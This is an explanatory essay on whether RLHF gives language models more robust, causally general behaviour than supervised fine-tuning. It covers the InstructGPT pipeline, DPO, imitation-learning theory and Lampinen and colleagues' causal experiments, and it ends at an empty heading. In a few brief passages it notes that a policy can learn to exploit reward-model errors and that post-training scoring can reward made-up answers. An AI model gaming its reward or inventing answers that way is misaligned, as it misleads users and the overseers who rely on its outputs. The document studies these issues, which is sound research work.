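# Does RLHF produce more robust and causally general behaviour than supervised training?

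## What supervised fine-tuning and RLHF each learn from

Chatbot developers start with a language model trained to predict text, then train it further to answer requests. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model example answers to copy. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has the model write its own answers and rewards those that people would probably prefer. Many assistants go through both, in that order. Researchers disagree about whether RLHF makes behaviour more reliable in unfamiliar conditions than SFT does, and whether it gives a model a better understanding of cause and effect.

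In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) expected that agents or language models fine-tuned in an active setting, or with more sophisticated causal corrections, would generally develop "more robust and generalizable causal strategies than those trained in purely passive settings". An active learner learns from the results of its own actions, while a passive learner learns from a record of what others did. The paper's example of active training for language models was RLHF.

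They did not test this expectation or compare an RLHF model with an SFT model. The sentence comes from their discussion, where they warn that their main result, that passive training can go surprisingly far, does not mean it works as well as active training. Their simulated agents learned by copying an expert, and their one language model, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, had no fine-tuning.

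### One prompt, from pretraining to RLHF

The standard recipe for RLHF on a general assistant comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. One of their sample prompts, "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career", can illustrate every stage of the recipe.

In pretraining, the model works through a vast amount of text and learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. It thereby gives a probability to any answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, namely the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens:

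$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the part of the answer before token $t$. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats such a model as a policy, which in reinforcement learning is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. The situation is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. A model that has only been pretrained might continue the career prompt with five ideas, or with six more prompts of the same kind. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a model that continues a question about the capital of France with one about the capital of Germany.

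SFT comes next. A contractor writes a good list of five ideas, and training raises the probability of that list. Over a set $D$ of prompts with such answers, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

A token the model gave probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, and one it gave 0.01 adds 4.6, so the least expected tokens count most. Pretraining uses the same loss, except that, as Lambert explains, SFT leaves the prompt's tokens out of the sum. The only target is the contractor's wording, so producing an equally good list with five different ideas would not reduce the loss. The model also gets no practice in continuing its own text, because $y_{<t}$ is always the contractor's.

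The SFT model is also the first stage of RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues trained theirs on about 13,000 prompts. In the second stage the SFT model writes several answers to the career prompt, and people rank them. A second network, the reward model, then learns to give each answer a score $r(x,y)$ that predicts the rankings. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons:

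$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of the two answers, $P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$ is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If one list scores 2 and another scores 1, the formula predicts that people pick the higher-scoring list 73% of the time. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. Fitting the reward model means minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the recorded comparisons, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one.

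In the third stage the model writes a new answer to the career prompt. Nobody reads it. The reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, in InstructGPT's case proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes the tokens of better-than-expected answers more likely and those of worse ones less likely. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts here, with no human labels. The objective is to maximise

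$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution over answers has moved from that of the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. For a single sampled answer, the penalty is $\beta$ times the logarithm of how many times more likely that answer has become. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value that Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) used in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, an answer that has become 22,000 times as likely loses half a point of reward. The main reason for the penalty, according to Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) in *Direct Preference Optimization*, is that the reward model is accurate only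 for answers like those it learned from.

RLHF is therefore only partly active. Its first stage is SFT, and its second is supervised learning on comparisons that people have already made. In InstructGPT, most of those comparisons were between outputs of the supervised models, and only some came from models already trained with PPO. The model learns from its own fresh attempts only in the third stage. If an RLHF model is more robust than an SFT model, the cause could be either those attempts or the comparisons, from which the model learns what to avoid as well as what to imitate.

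### Who writes the outputs, and what scores them

On-policy data are outputs (or "rollouts") sampled from the current version of the model in training. Offline data are a set that stays fixed as the model changes. Zhao and colleagues define on-policy learning by the source of the text, whereas "offline" traditionally describes whether collection has stopped. Answers sampled from the model on Monday are on-policy that day. If training continues on the same answers all week, the data are offline, and they resemble the model's current behaviour less with each update.

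| Method | Who writes the outputs | What scores them |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | People or another model | Nothing; every example counts as correct |
| Best-of-N | The model, N times per prompt | A reward model; the top answer goes to the user and no training follows |
| DPO | Usually an earlier version of the model, or other models | A recorded preference within each pair |
| PPO-style RLHF | The current model | A reward model |
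| RLVR | The current model | A program that checks the answer |

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs a little more explanation, because it pursues the same objective as RLHF without a separate reward model and, in its usual form, without new samples. The RLHF objective has a known best solution: take the starting model's probability for each answer, multiply it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues solved that relation for the reward. It comes out as $\beta \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only differences between scores, the prompt term cancels. What remains is a loss on the model itself:

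$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log \sigma(s_w - s_l)\big]$$

Here $s_w$ is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the preferred answer's probability under the model being trained to its probability under the starting model, and $s_l$ is the same quantity for the rejected answer.

For the career prompt, DPO would take one preferred list and one rejected list from the file and widen the gap between their probabilities, measured against the starting model. Ordinary DPO is a useful comparison for PPO-style RLHF because both can use the same human preferences and have the same optimum, but only PPO samples from the model as it learns. Best-of-N uses the reward model to choose among the SFT model's answers and leaves the SFT model unchanged, so any gain over plain SFT comes from selection alone.

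*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a function that checks the answer and gives a fixed reward if it is correct and nothing otherwise. In Lambert's example, the sum of all primes below 20, a few lines of code can confirm the answer 77, but no such code exists for the career prompt.

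### Four things that "robust" can mean

In one sense, robustness is good performance on unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), inputs. For example, a model trained to summarise forum posts might be given news articles. Kirk and colleagues also report the generalisation gap, which is the score on familiar inputs minus the score on OOD ones. The gap can mislead on its own. A model that falls from 90 to 80 has a larger gap than one that falls from 60 to 55, but most users would prefer the first. The choice of baseline also matters. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could follow instructions about code, and sometimes in other languages, although its fine-tuning data contained few such instructions. They compared it with GPT-3, so the result does not separate the effect of RLHF from that of the earlier SFT.

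Robustness can also mean recovery from one's own mistakes. If the model's list of career ideas goes wrong at the second item, the rest of the response continues from a flawed text that no contractor would have written. SFT examples rarely show how to recover from such errors, while a model that trains on its own outputs makes them during training and gets a score for what it does next. Lampinen and colleagues gave a version of this argument as one reason for their expectation. They said that purely positive examples can be hard to learn from without some correction of the learner's own departures from good behaviour.

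Some researchers have retention in mind, meaning that the model keeps its earlier abilities when it learns something new. RLHF does not automatically prevent the loss of those abilities, which is called forgetting. Ouyang and colleagues found that their model scored below GPT-3 on reading comprehension tests and French-to-English translation, among other tasks. They greatly reduced these losses by mixing updates on pretraining text into the PPO stage.

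The 2023 conjecture was narrower and concerned acting correctly under a new causal structure. A causal strategy is a way of finding out what causes what and using that knowledge to reach a goal. The test is a world whose causes differ from those in training, such as a machine with the same buttons but different wiring. A model could summarise unfamiliar articles well and retain what it had learned, yet still press the button that used to work, so evidence that it has one of these abilities does not show whether it has the others. Even for unfamiliar inputs, there was little evidence at first. Kirk and colleagues noted that, with few exceptions, earlier studies of RLHF had tested models on the same kind of inputs they were trained on.

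### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts causal questions into three levels, which aspirin can illustrate. At the level of association, we observe who took aspirin and who has a headache. People who took aspirin may well have more headaches than others, because a headache is why they took it. At the level of intervention, we ask what will happen to my headache if I take an aspirin. Pearl writes this as $P(y \mid do(x))$, to distinguish setting $x$ from merely observing it, $P(y \mid x)$. At the counterfactual level, we ask whether my headache, which went away after I took the aspirin, would have gone away anyway. An answer at a higher level can settle questions at lower levels, but lower-level answers can't settle higher-level questions, even with more data of the same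 kind.

*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic where the treatment that looks better in the records is worse when given to everyone. Doctors there give treatment A to the oldest fifth of patients, none of whom recovers under either treatment, and treatment B to everyone else. With one set of numbers that the paper's model allows, the records show recovery rates of 0% for A and 37.5% for B, but giving A to the whole population would cure 40%, compared with 30% for B. Age is the confounder because it affects both treatment and outcome. A learner that copied the doctors' records without knowing patients' ages would favour B, the worse treatment.

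Park and Lee place supervised learning at the level of association and the bandit problem, in which a learner picks an action and sees its payoff, at the level of intervention. Lambert notes that RLHF is usually a bandit problem, because the model answers one prompt, receives one score, and then gets an unrelated prompt. This makes the conjecture look plausible, but the model controls only its own answer, and the only consequence it observes is the reward model's score. By sampling, it can discover what raises the score, perhaps a longer list or a warmer tone, but not whether any of the five ideas would revive a career, because nobody tries them. SFT data, meanwhile, need not be purely observational. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a written account of an experiment still records an intervention, even for a reader who did not run the experiment.

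### Evidence from verifiable rewards

Much of the recent evidence comparing SFT with reinforcement learning comes from RLVR, which Lambert now counts among the main areas of innovation in post-training. Applying this evidence to RLHF is an inference. RLVR and PPO-style RLHF both sample from the current model, so results that depend on where the training outputs come from have a fair chance of carrying over. Results that depend on reliably checking the answer are much less likely to, because a reward model only approximates what people want and a policy can learn to exploit its errors.

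Lambert writes that RLHF generalises far better across domains than instruction fine-tuning does, and cites two works in support. One is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) by Chu and colleagues, which used an arithmetic card game and navigation through city streets as tasks. In both, a program could check the model's answers and the reward involved no human preferences, so the paper did not test RLHF.

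## The view that a model must act to learn robust behaviour

Long before chatbots, engineers who trained robots and driving systems to copy experts found that a system could match the expert closely on recorded data and still perform badly once it was in control. Their explanations for this failure are the main support for Lampinen and colleagues' expectation that active training gives more robust behaviour, and they fit Pearl's claim that one cannot answer questions about intervention from observation alone. In robotics, supervised copying of recorded actions is called behaviour cloning. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats SFT as closely related to behaviour cloning, with the same weaknesses.

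### Small errors that compound

A clone trains only on situations the expert reached. After one mistake, it may end up in a situation the expert never reached, where it is likely to go wrong again because it has had no training there. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts from an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell on how much this can worsen the clone's performance.

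Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and that in the expert's situations the clone departs from the expert's choice with probability $\epsilon$ per step. The chance that it has made a mistake by step $t$ is at most $t\epsilon$. In the worst case it never recovers and pays the full cost of 1 at every later step, so

$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} t\,\epsilon \;=\; \frac{T(T+1)}{2}\,\epsilon \;\le\; T^2\epsilon$$

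With a 1% error rate at each step, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If the first error makes every later step fail too, the clone fails on average 37 of the 100 steps. Over 10 steps the average would be about half a step, so a task ten times as long leads to about seventy times as many failed steps.

Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen that is closer to SFT. A model learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item, but at test time it has to use its own previous output. By his formula, a 1% error rate in training leads to about 29 wrong items in a sequence of 100.

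The calculation changes if one measures the error rate in the situations that the learner itself reaches. If the learner controls the first $k$ steps and the expert then takes over, moving the handover one step later changes only who chooses at that step. The two choose differently with probability $\epsilon$, and when they do, the expert loses at most $u$ steps recovering. Moving the handover from the start of a $T$-step task to its end therefore adds an expected loss of at most $uT\epsilon$ steps. If a mistake takes one step to repair, a 1% error rate over 100 steps gives an expected loss of 1 step, compared with 37 for the clone that never recovers. The gain disappears when mistakes can't be repaired, because $u$ is then about as large as $T$.

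To get a low error rate in the learner's own situations, Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a clone on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the clone act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of them.
4. Add those answers to the data, retrain on everything, and repeat.

DAgger beat earlier methods at steering in a kart-racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. It uses no reward, and every update is supervised, with an expert's actions as the labels. Its success is therefore evidence for training a model on the situations its own actions lead to, not for reinforcement learning as such. The feedback is also richer than in RLHF, where nobody shows the model what the next word should have been.

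### When copying is enough

For over a decade, many theorists took the quadratic cost to be a basic weakness of cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of it came from the analysis. They studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is the SFT loss, and proved that for an expert who always makes the same choice in the same situation, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

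$$\text{expert's reward} - \text{clone's reward} \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of complete demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner could learn, and $R$ is the maximum reward for a whole run. The number of steps, $T$, does not appear in the formula, but if every step can earn a point, then $R$ equals $T$ and the lost reward grows in proportion to $T$. Theorists had thought this proportional growth was possible only with interaction.

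The reason is that a 1% error rate can be spread over 100-step runs in different ways. If errors occur independently at each step, 63% of runs contain at least one, so a few complete demonstrations are enough to reveal the problem. If the errors all fall in one run out of every hundred, it takes around a hundred demonstrations to notice, but the other 99 runs are perfect and the average loss is one step per run. The old calculation combined the slow learning of the second case with the high loss of the first. Foster and colleagues count whole runs instead. The clone and the expert follow the same path until their first disagreement, so the chance that a run contains a disagreement is the same whichever of them is in control, and it doesn't increase when the clone later reaches states the expert doesn't visit.

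The guarantee needs several conditions:

- The learner must be able to represent the expert's policy exactly.
- One set of parameters must govern all the steps. Transformers, the networks behind chatbots, meet this condition.
- The total reward must have a limit.
- For the proportional result, the expert must be consistent. When the expert's choices vary at random, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the number of steps. That lower bound applies to interactive learners too, so it is no argument for acting.

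Under these conditions, no interactive method does better in general, even where mistakes are easy to repair. Interaction can still do better on particular problems, and Foster and colleagues construct three. In the first, the expert's opening move is very complicated but easy to correct afterwards, so DAgger needs to learn only the correction, whereas a cloner has to learn the move itself. In the second, the expert reports how much worse each alternative would be, and only a learner that chooses its own situations can use this information. This feedback is the closest of the three to a reward. In the third, the learner can visit a revealing situation that the expert had no reason to enter. Foster and colleagues call the first and third problems somewhat contrived.

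The experiments by Foster and colleagues mostly agree with their theory. They cloned a simulated walking figure and an Atari player, gave each clone the same architecture as its expert, and varied the length of the task from 50 to 500 steps. As the task got longer, the walking clone's shortfall relative to its expert stayed about level, and the Atari clone's shrank. In the one language task, a small transformer learned from another how to close a string of brackets in the right order, and its shortfall grew with the length of the string. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert having to be more complex to handle longer strings, and a rough measure of the expert network's complexity did rise with length. That explanation is reasonable, but longer outputs still hurt the clone in the only test on text.

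### Copying an effect of the expert's action

A clone can also learn the wrong reason for what the expert did. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an example in which two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One is trained on the full view from the driver's seat, including a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the other on the same view with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings well. On the road, the second drives properly, but the first brakes only when the light is already on. The light almost perfectly predicted braking in the recordings, but only because an expert was working the pedal.

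The previous action can mislead a clone in the same way. If a driver changes action once every 20 steps, the rule "repeat the last action" is right 95% of the time on recorded data, but a car that follows it never changes action.

De Haan and colleagues tested this on two standard control tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, and three Atari games. They trained some clones with the previous action added to the input, for instance as a small number in the corner of the game screen, and others without it. All the clones reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations, but those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the clone given the extra number scored lower in play despite having lower error on held-out data. De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in driving results from Wang and colleagues, who used a realistic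 video game. A clone given the car's past positions predicted the expert's actions better than one without them, but it covered about half the distance and had 6.5 collisions compared with 3.4. Wang and colleagues had not looked for causal confusion, so De Haan and colleagues inferred it from these results.

To remedy this, de Haan and colleagues first trained one network to imitate the expert from any subset of its inputs, which gave a separate policy for each guess about which inputs were real causes. They then used interaction to find the right guess. One method ran some of the policies and used only the total reward of each run. It came close to the unconfounded clone's performance within tens of runs on MountainCar and Hopper, and on two Atari games, including Pong, it matched an unconfounded clone that used the same compressed images. The other method queried the expert about the situations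 in which the policies disagreed most. It did better than DAgger with far fewer queries (DAgger needed tens of thousands on Hopper), but it failed on the Atari games.

So a single score per run, which RLHF also supplies, can be enough to correct a causal mistake. Here, though, the score came from the real task, and the system learned no new skill from it. The system only used the score to select one of many policies that supervised training had already produced.

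Interaction is not the only way to address the problem. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that de Haan and colleagues worked in simplified environments with a deliberately added misleading variable. It deals with the previous-action problem from recorded data alone, using the knowledge that the previous action misleads the clone. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where human players looked to steer a clone towards the parts of the image that mattered. Both methods rely on someone supplying information that ordinary demonstrations leave out. Foster and colleagues accept that failures of this sort probably occur in practice and say that current theory is too coarse to explain them.

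### Treating one's own choice as evidence

In the brake-light case, the learner could see everything the expert saw. Foster and colleagues' guarantee also assumes that the learner can see the situation on which the expert's choice depends. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) consider experts who know something the learner can't observe.

Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. The expert knows which is which and always opens the right box. A model trained on records of this learns, correctly, that whichever box the expert opens will contain the prize. Now the model has to choose. It has no idea where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. If it then uses its learned probabilities to predict what is inside, it predicts a prize with certainty, because in every record where someone opened box 1 the prize was there.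 The two ways of treating the choice give

$$P(\text{prize} \mid a) = 1, \qquad P(\text{prize} \mid do(a)) = \tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 0 = \tfrac12$$

The expert's choice was evidence about the prize because the expert knew where it was. A model that treats its own choice as evidence too makes a mistake that Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion. Treating the choice as an intervention, $do(a)$, avoids this mistake by removing the link from the hidden cause to the action, so the model learns only from what it finds in the box.

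Over repeated choices it can become stubborn. In their second example there are five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60% of the time and each other arm 10% of the time. A model that imitates this expert starts with a 20% belief in each arm, happens to pull arm 3, and wins nothing. Bayes' rule then gives these beliefs about which arm is best:

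| | Before the pull | After, with the pull counted as evidence | After, with the pull treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 3 | 20% | 33% | 8% |
| Each other arm | 20% | 17% | 23% |

Losing has made the deluded model more confident that arm 3 is the best. An expert would be six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it were the best, while a loss is only three times as likely if it is not, so each losing pull doubles the odds of arm 3 against any other arm. In one of the paper's 20-round simulations, the model pulled the same wrong arm 19 times and won five times. Only one of three such runs settled on the best arm. With past pulls treated as interventions, the model was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three runs.

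Neither more demonstrations nor a larger model removes this bias, because the missing information is not in the recordings. Ortega and colleagues propose a training method resembling DAgger, in which the model acts and an expert who knows the hidden fact then says what the right action would have been. They describe learning the same thing from recordings alone as an open problem. They also say that counting its own actions as evidence does little harm if the model's observations are informative enough to reveal the hidden fact.

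For language models, the hidden fact may be what a writer knew or intended. In the paper's hypothetical example, a fast-food chatbot says cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer says the menu has tacos instead, and the chatbot agrees, but it says cheeseburgers again the next time the customer asks. The chatbot's first claim is part of the text it continues, and in human writing such a claim usually comes from someone who has seen the menu.

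### Training a model to answer what it does not know

The contractors who write SFT answers are experts of this kind, because they know things that the model has not learned. In 2023 John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, used this to argue for reinforcement learning. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported an example from his talk in which the training data pair a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film with the answer "Solo". If the model picked up that fact in pretraining, this trains it to report what it has learned, but otherwise it trains the model to produce a film title without having learned one.

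Goldberg (2023) makes the argument at greater length. Whoever writes the training answers cannot tell which of them the model has already learned. For the others, the best outcome is that the model memorises that single answer, which does little good. If it generalises instead, it learns to make up plausible answers. The SFT loss worsens the problem because it gives the most weight to the least expected tokens, which a fact new to the model is likely to contain.

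With a reward on its own answers, the model can find out which of its guesses tend to be wrong. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $c$. A model whose answer is right with probability $p$ gains by answering only if

$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With $c = 3$, the model should answer when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Nobody has to identify those questions in advance, because the scores depend on how the model's own attempts turn out. In Schulman's account, cloning can teach a model how to express uncertainty, and reinforcement learning teaches it when to do so.

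If a wrong answer is penalised no more than an admission of ignorance, then $c = 0$ and the model always does better to guess. Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on theoretical work with Adam Kalai and others, argues that post-training encourages made-up answers for this reason. Goldberg recommended a strong penalty for errors and a middling score for abstaining, but warned that the balance is hard to get right and that a model might start to say "I don't know" far too often. Reward also can't reinforce a response the model never gives, so Goldberg would begin with some supervised examples of abstaining.

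Goldberg also argued more generally that a careless teacher who gives only positive examples can leave out the case that would have shown the learner its mistake. A learner that can test its own idea and be told it is wrong is much harder to mislead.

Goldberg wrote that the argument about knowledge "provably holds", which is too strong. Some training answers will certainly be unknown to the model, but only experiments can show how strongly training on them teaches the model a general habit of guessing, and the post reports none. Goldberg also counts any method that uses an outside score as reinforcement learning, so even if the argument is right, it does not show that a method like PPO is necessary.

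### What carries over to a single answer

When RLHF trains a model on single answers, no outside environment, such as a road, a slot machine or a customer, responds to them. An agent that browses the web or uses tools does get such responses. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeats an objection from robotics, that agents trained only on demonstrations never see the results of their own actions. When a model gives only a single answer, some of the four arguments apply more than others.

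Errors can still compound because the answer is a sequence, and RLHF does give the model practice in continuing its own text. But length alone is a weak reason to expect an advantage from RLHF, because SFT already uses the loss and shared parameters that Foster and colleagues require. SFT's weaknesses are that contractors differ from one another, which also hurts interactive learners, and that they write from knowledge the model lacks. RLHF also gives little information about mistakes because, as Goldberg notes, a score at the end does not identify which part of the answer was bad.

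A model trained on contractors' answers could also develop causal confusion by picking up a misleading cue, such as a confident tone that went with correct answers in the training data. De Haan and colleagues removed such errors with reward from the real task or fresh advice from the expert. RLHF instead relies on a reward model, which can pick up misleading cues of its own. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study of three robot tasks in which rewards learned from people's preferences showed causal confusion even with large numbers of comparisons. RLHF can therefore correct only the policy's errors that the reward model does not share.

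Self-delusion can occur within one answer. For example, a model may invent a film title in its first sentence and then, with the title now part of the text, supply a plot and a director. Schulman lists continuing an earlier mistake among the causes of made-up answers. The solution in the slot-machine example was to learn from the result of each pull, but a model gets no results while it is writing a single answer. RLHF can at best make such answers less likely in future, if the reward model gives them lower scores.

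The argument about knowledge carries over most directly because it requires only a score that depends on whether the answer is true, not an environment. RLHF supplies that score imperfectly. Schulman pointed out that the people comparing answers often lack the information to check them, and that a reward model trained on rankings poorly measures how much better one answer is than another. These differences matter because the rule for when to abstain depends on how much worse a wrong answer scores than "I don't know", compared with how much better a right one scores.

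## The view that passive data can be enough

Pearl argues that a system that only fits observed data can learn only associations, whatever its training objective. Pretraining and SFT both fit a fixed body of text, so his argument seems to imply that neither can teach a model about the effects of interventions.

Lampinen and colleagues answer that a written account can record an intervention. Such accounts are common in the text that models learn from. For example, a scientist reports an experiment, or a programmer changes one line, runs the program again and explains why the error is gone.

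In a later interview with Mackenzie (2023), *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Pearl conceded that the restrictions of his hierarchy no longer hold when the data are text, because text may contain information about interventions and counterfactuals. He had asked ChatGPT about a firing squad, and after some prompting it correctly answered that the prisoner would still have died if one of the two soldiers had not fired. But he thought ChatGPT had no causal model of its own and would need the same prompting again for an inoculation problem with the same structure.

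Pearl gave reinforcement learning only partial credit too, placing it at "level one and three-fourths". A program that has played many games of chess can learn that one move leads to checkmate more often than another, but this doesn't teach it about a third move it hasn't tried or the effect of combining two actions. If he is right, neither practice nor reading guarantees causal generalisation, and both kinds of learner need some way to investigate cases they have never met.

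### Copying an expert who experiments

Passive data can't contain the facts about a system that nobody has yet examined, but they can contain a method for finding those facts out. Lampinen and colleagues build their formal argument on this difference. They consider a system of $n$ variables joined by cause-and-effect links that never form a loop (a directed acyclic graph). An action sets one variable to a chosen value. The training records show an expert dealing with many such systems, each with different links, and always in two phases:

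$$\underbrace{do(X_1 = x_1),\;\ldots,\;do(X_n = x_n)}_{\text{experiment on every variable}},\quad \underbrace{do(X_i = x)}_{\text{act to reach the goal}}$$

The argument then has three steps:

1. The experiments are the same list of actions whatever the links are, so a copier that has learned the list can carry it out on a new system.
2. After setting each variable and watching which others move, the copier has all the information it needs to work out the links.
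3. The expert's last action depended only on the goal and on the results of the experiments. The copier can see both, so nothing in principle stops it from learning how one leads to the other.

The third step avoids the problem that Ortega and colleagues found with experts who know something the learner can't observe, because here the expert starts out ignorant and the learner can observe everything the expert finds out. The argument also assumes that setting one variable at a time is informative enough. If two causes work only in combination, the expert has to set them together, which takes more experiments.

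None of this shows that a real network will learn the general rule. It could instead memorise which actions suited the systems in its training data, and only an experiment can show which it has done.

### A causal link that never appeared in training

In the main experiment, each episode had five variables, A to E, with new links, strengths and amounts of noise. The agent had five steps to experiment and was then told to make one variable as large as possible. It could set any variable to 4 or −4. Lampinen and colleagues trained it by behaviour cloning on an expert who tested every variable and then took the best action.

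D did not influence E, even indirectly, in any of the 1,277 link structures that the training data allowed, although the two could vary together through a common cause. At test, the agent had to maximise E in systems where E depended mainly on D. In some of these systems D was the best variable to set, and in others it lay on the path between the best variable and E. Each variable had its own input slot and its own actions, so the network's design did not help it treat D like the other variables.

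The agent came close to the maximum possible reward in both conditions. A simple rule of thumb might also score well, so Lampinen and colleagues compared its choices with four:

- Repeat whichever experiment gave the goal variable its highest value.
- Choose the variable whose setting changed the goal variable most, and reverse the sign if the change was downwards.
- Choose the variable with the steepest regression slope against the goal variable, taking each one separately.
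- Do the same with a single regression that controls for the other variables.

The first two rules can pick the wrong variable. Suppose A and B both affect C, with strengths 0.9 and 1.5, and the agent happened to test A at 4 and B at −4. Ignoring noise, the first test raises C to 3.6. The second would push C to −6, but the environment multiplies negative values by 0.2, so the agent sees only −1.2. Both rules choose A, although setting B to 4 would raise C to 6. An agent that has learned how the system works can correct for this shrinkage.

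The trained agent made the optimal choice significantly more often than any of the four rules did. When Lampinen and colleagues removed the shrinkage, the rules came closer to the optimum, as the example suggests, and the agent's advantage was smaller.

Two further tests show that the result depends on the agent being able to experiment before acting and on varied training data. Agents that could only watch the system, or that had to act at once, did much worse, even on the kinds of structure they had trained on. With 428 training structures instead of 1,277, the agent generalised less well, and with 195 it did poorly and began to overfit.

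That may help to explain why behaviour cloning performed badly when Kosoy and colleagues tried it on a related causal task in 2022, a result Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge. According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), agents trained by reinforcement learning also failed on that task. Both kinds of agent learned the causal structures they met in training but could not handle new ones, so copying was probably not the only cause.

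Testing every variable soon becomes impractical, so a second task had ten variables, of which only five mattered in any episode. A cue marked those five, and the expert tested only them. The agent learned to test only the marked variables, once each, and to use the results to reach its goal. It did this even for sets of five that it had never seen marked together. This is a limited form of experimental design, because the cue already identified which variables to test.

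### What an explanation can add

The remaining agent experiments used a game in which objects differ in colour, shape and texture. The agent earns a reward for picking the object that is unique in one of these features, but it isn't told which one. In the first three trials, it has a magic wand that changes one feature of an object. If it gives an object a unique colour, picks that object and gets no reward, then colour is not the rewarded feature. In the last trial, it has no wand, and each object is unique in a different feature.

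Cloned agents learned this from images and played equally well with combinations of features held back from training. They also coped when all three features had a harder starting arrangement, although at most two had in training. But they learned much less readily unless they were also trained to predict a sentence explaining each result, for example that shape was the feature that counted and this object was the only square.

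Explanations had a larger effect when the training data were ambiguous. In another version, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so no amount of data on rewards and choices could show which feature mattered. Lampinen and colleagues trained each agent to predict explanations that mentioned only one of these features, and varied the feature between agents. At test, a different object was unique in each feature, and each agent nearly always chose the object that was unique in the feature its explanations had mentioned.

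Some of the same researchers had earlier found the same effect in agents trained by reinforcement learning. These agents chose their own actions, but every object that earned a reward was unique in all three ways, so acting could not reveal which feature mattered either. In both cases, the explanations supplied the missing information. Likewise, if only answers that were both confident and correct earned high scores in RLHF, the policy could not learn from more sampling which quality earned the score.

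The language model in the paper, Chinchilla, played a text version of the wand game. Its prompt contained four complete example games, in which the feature that mattered was always one of the same two. It then played a game in which a third feature mattered. It usually succeeded when the examples included explanations and step-by-step reasoning, whichever feature the researchers held back. Either one helped by itself, but the two together were more reliable, and without either the model did not generalise to the third feature.

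This success was somewhat fragile. For each condition, Lampinen and colleagues wrote ten candidate prompts and kept the one that worked best on the two familiar features. The expert in the examples also had to test colour, shape and texture every time. Performance fell drastically when texture was the held-back feature and the expert stopped experimenting as soon as it found the answer, which is more efficient. In that case, no example included a test of texture or more than one failed experiment.

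### Conditions on the result

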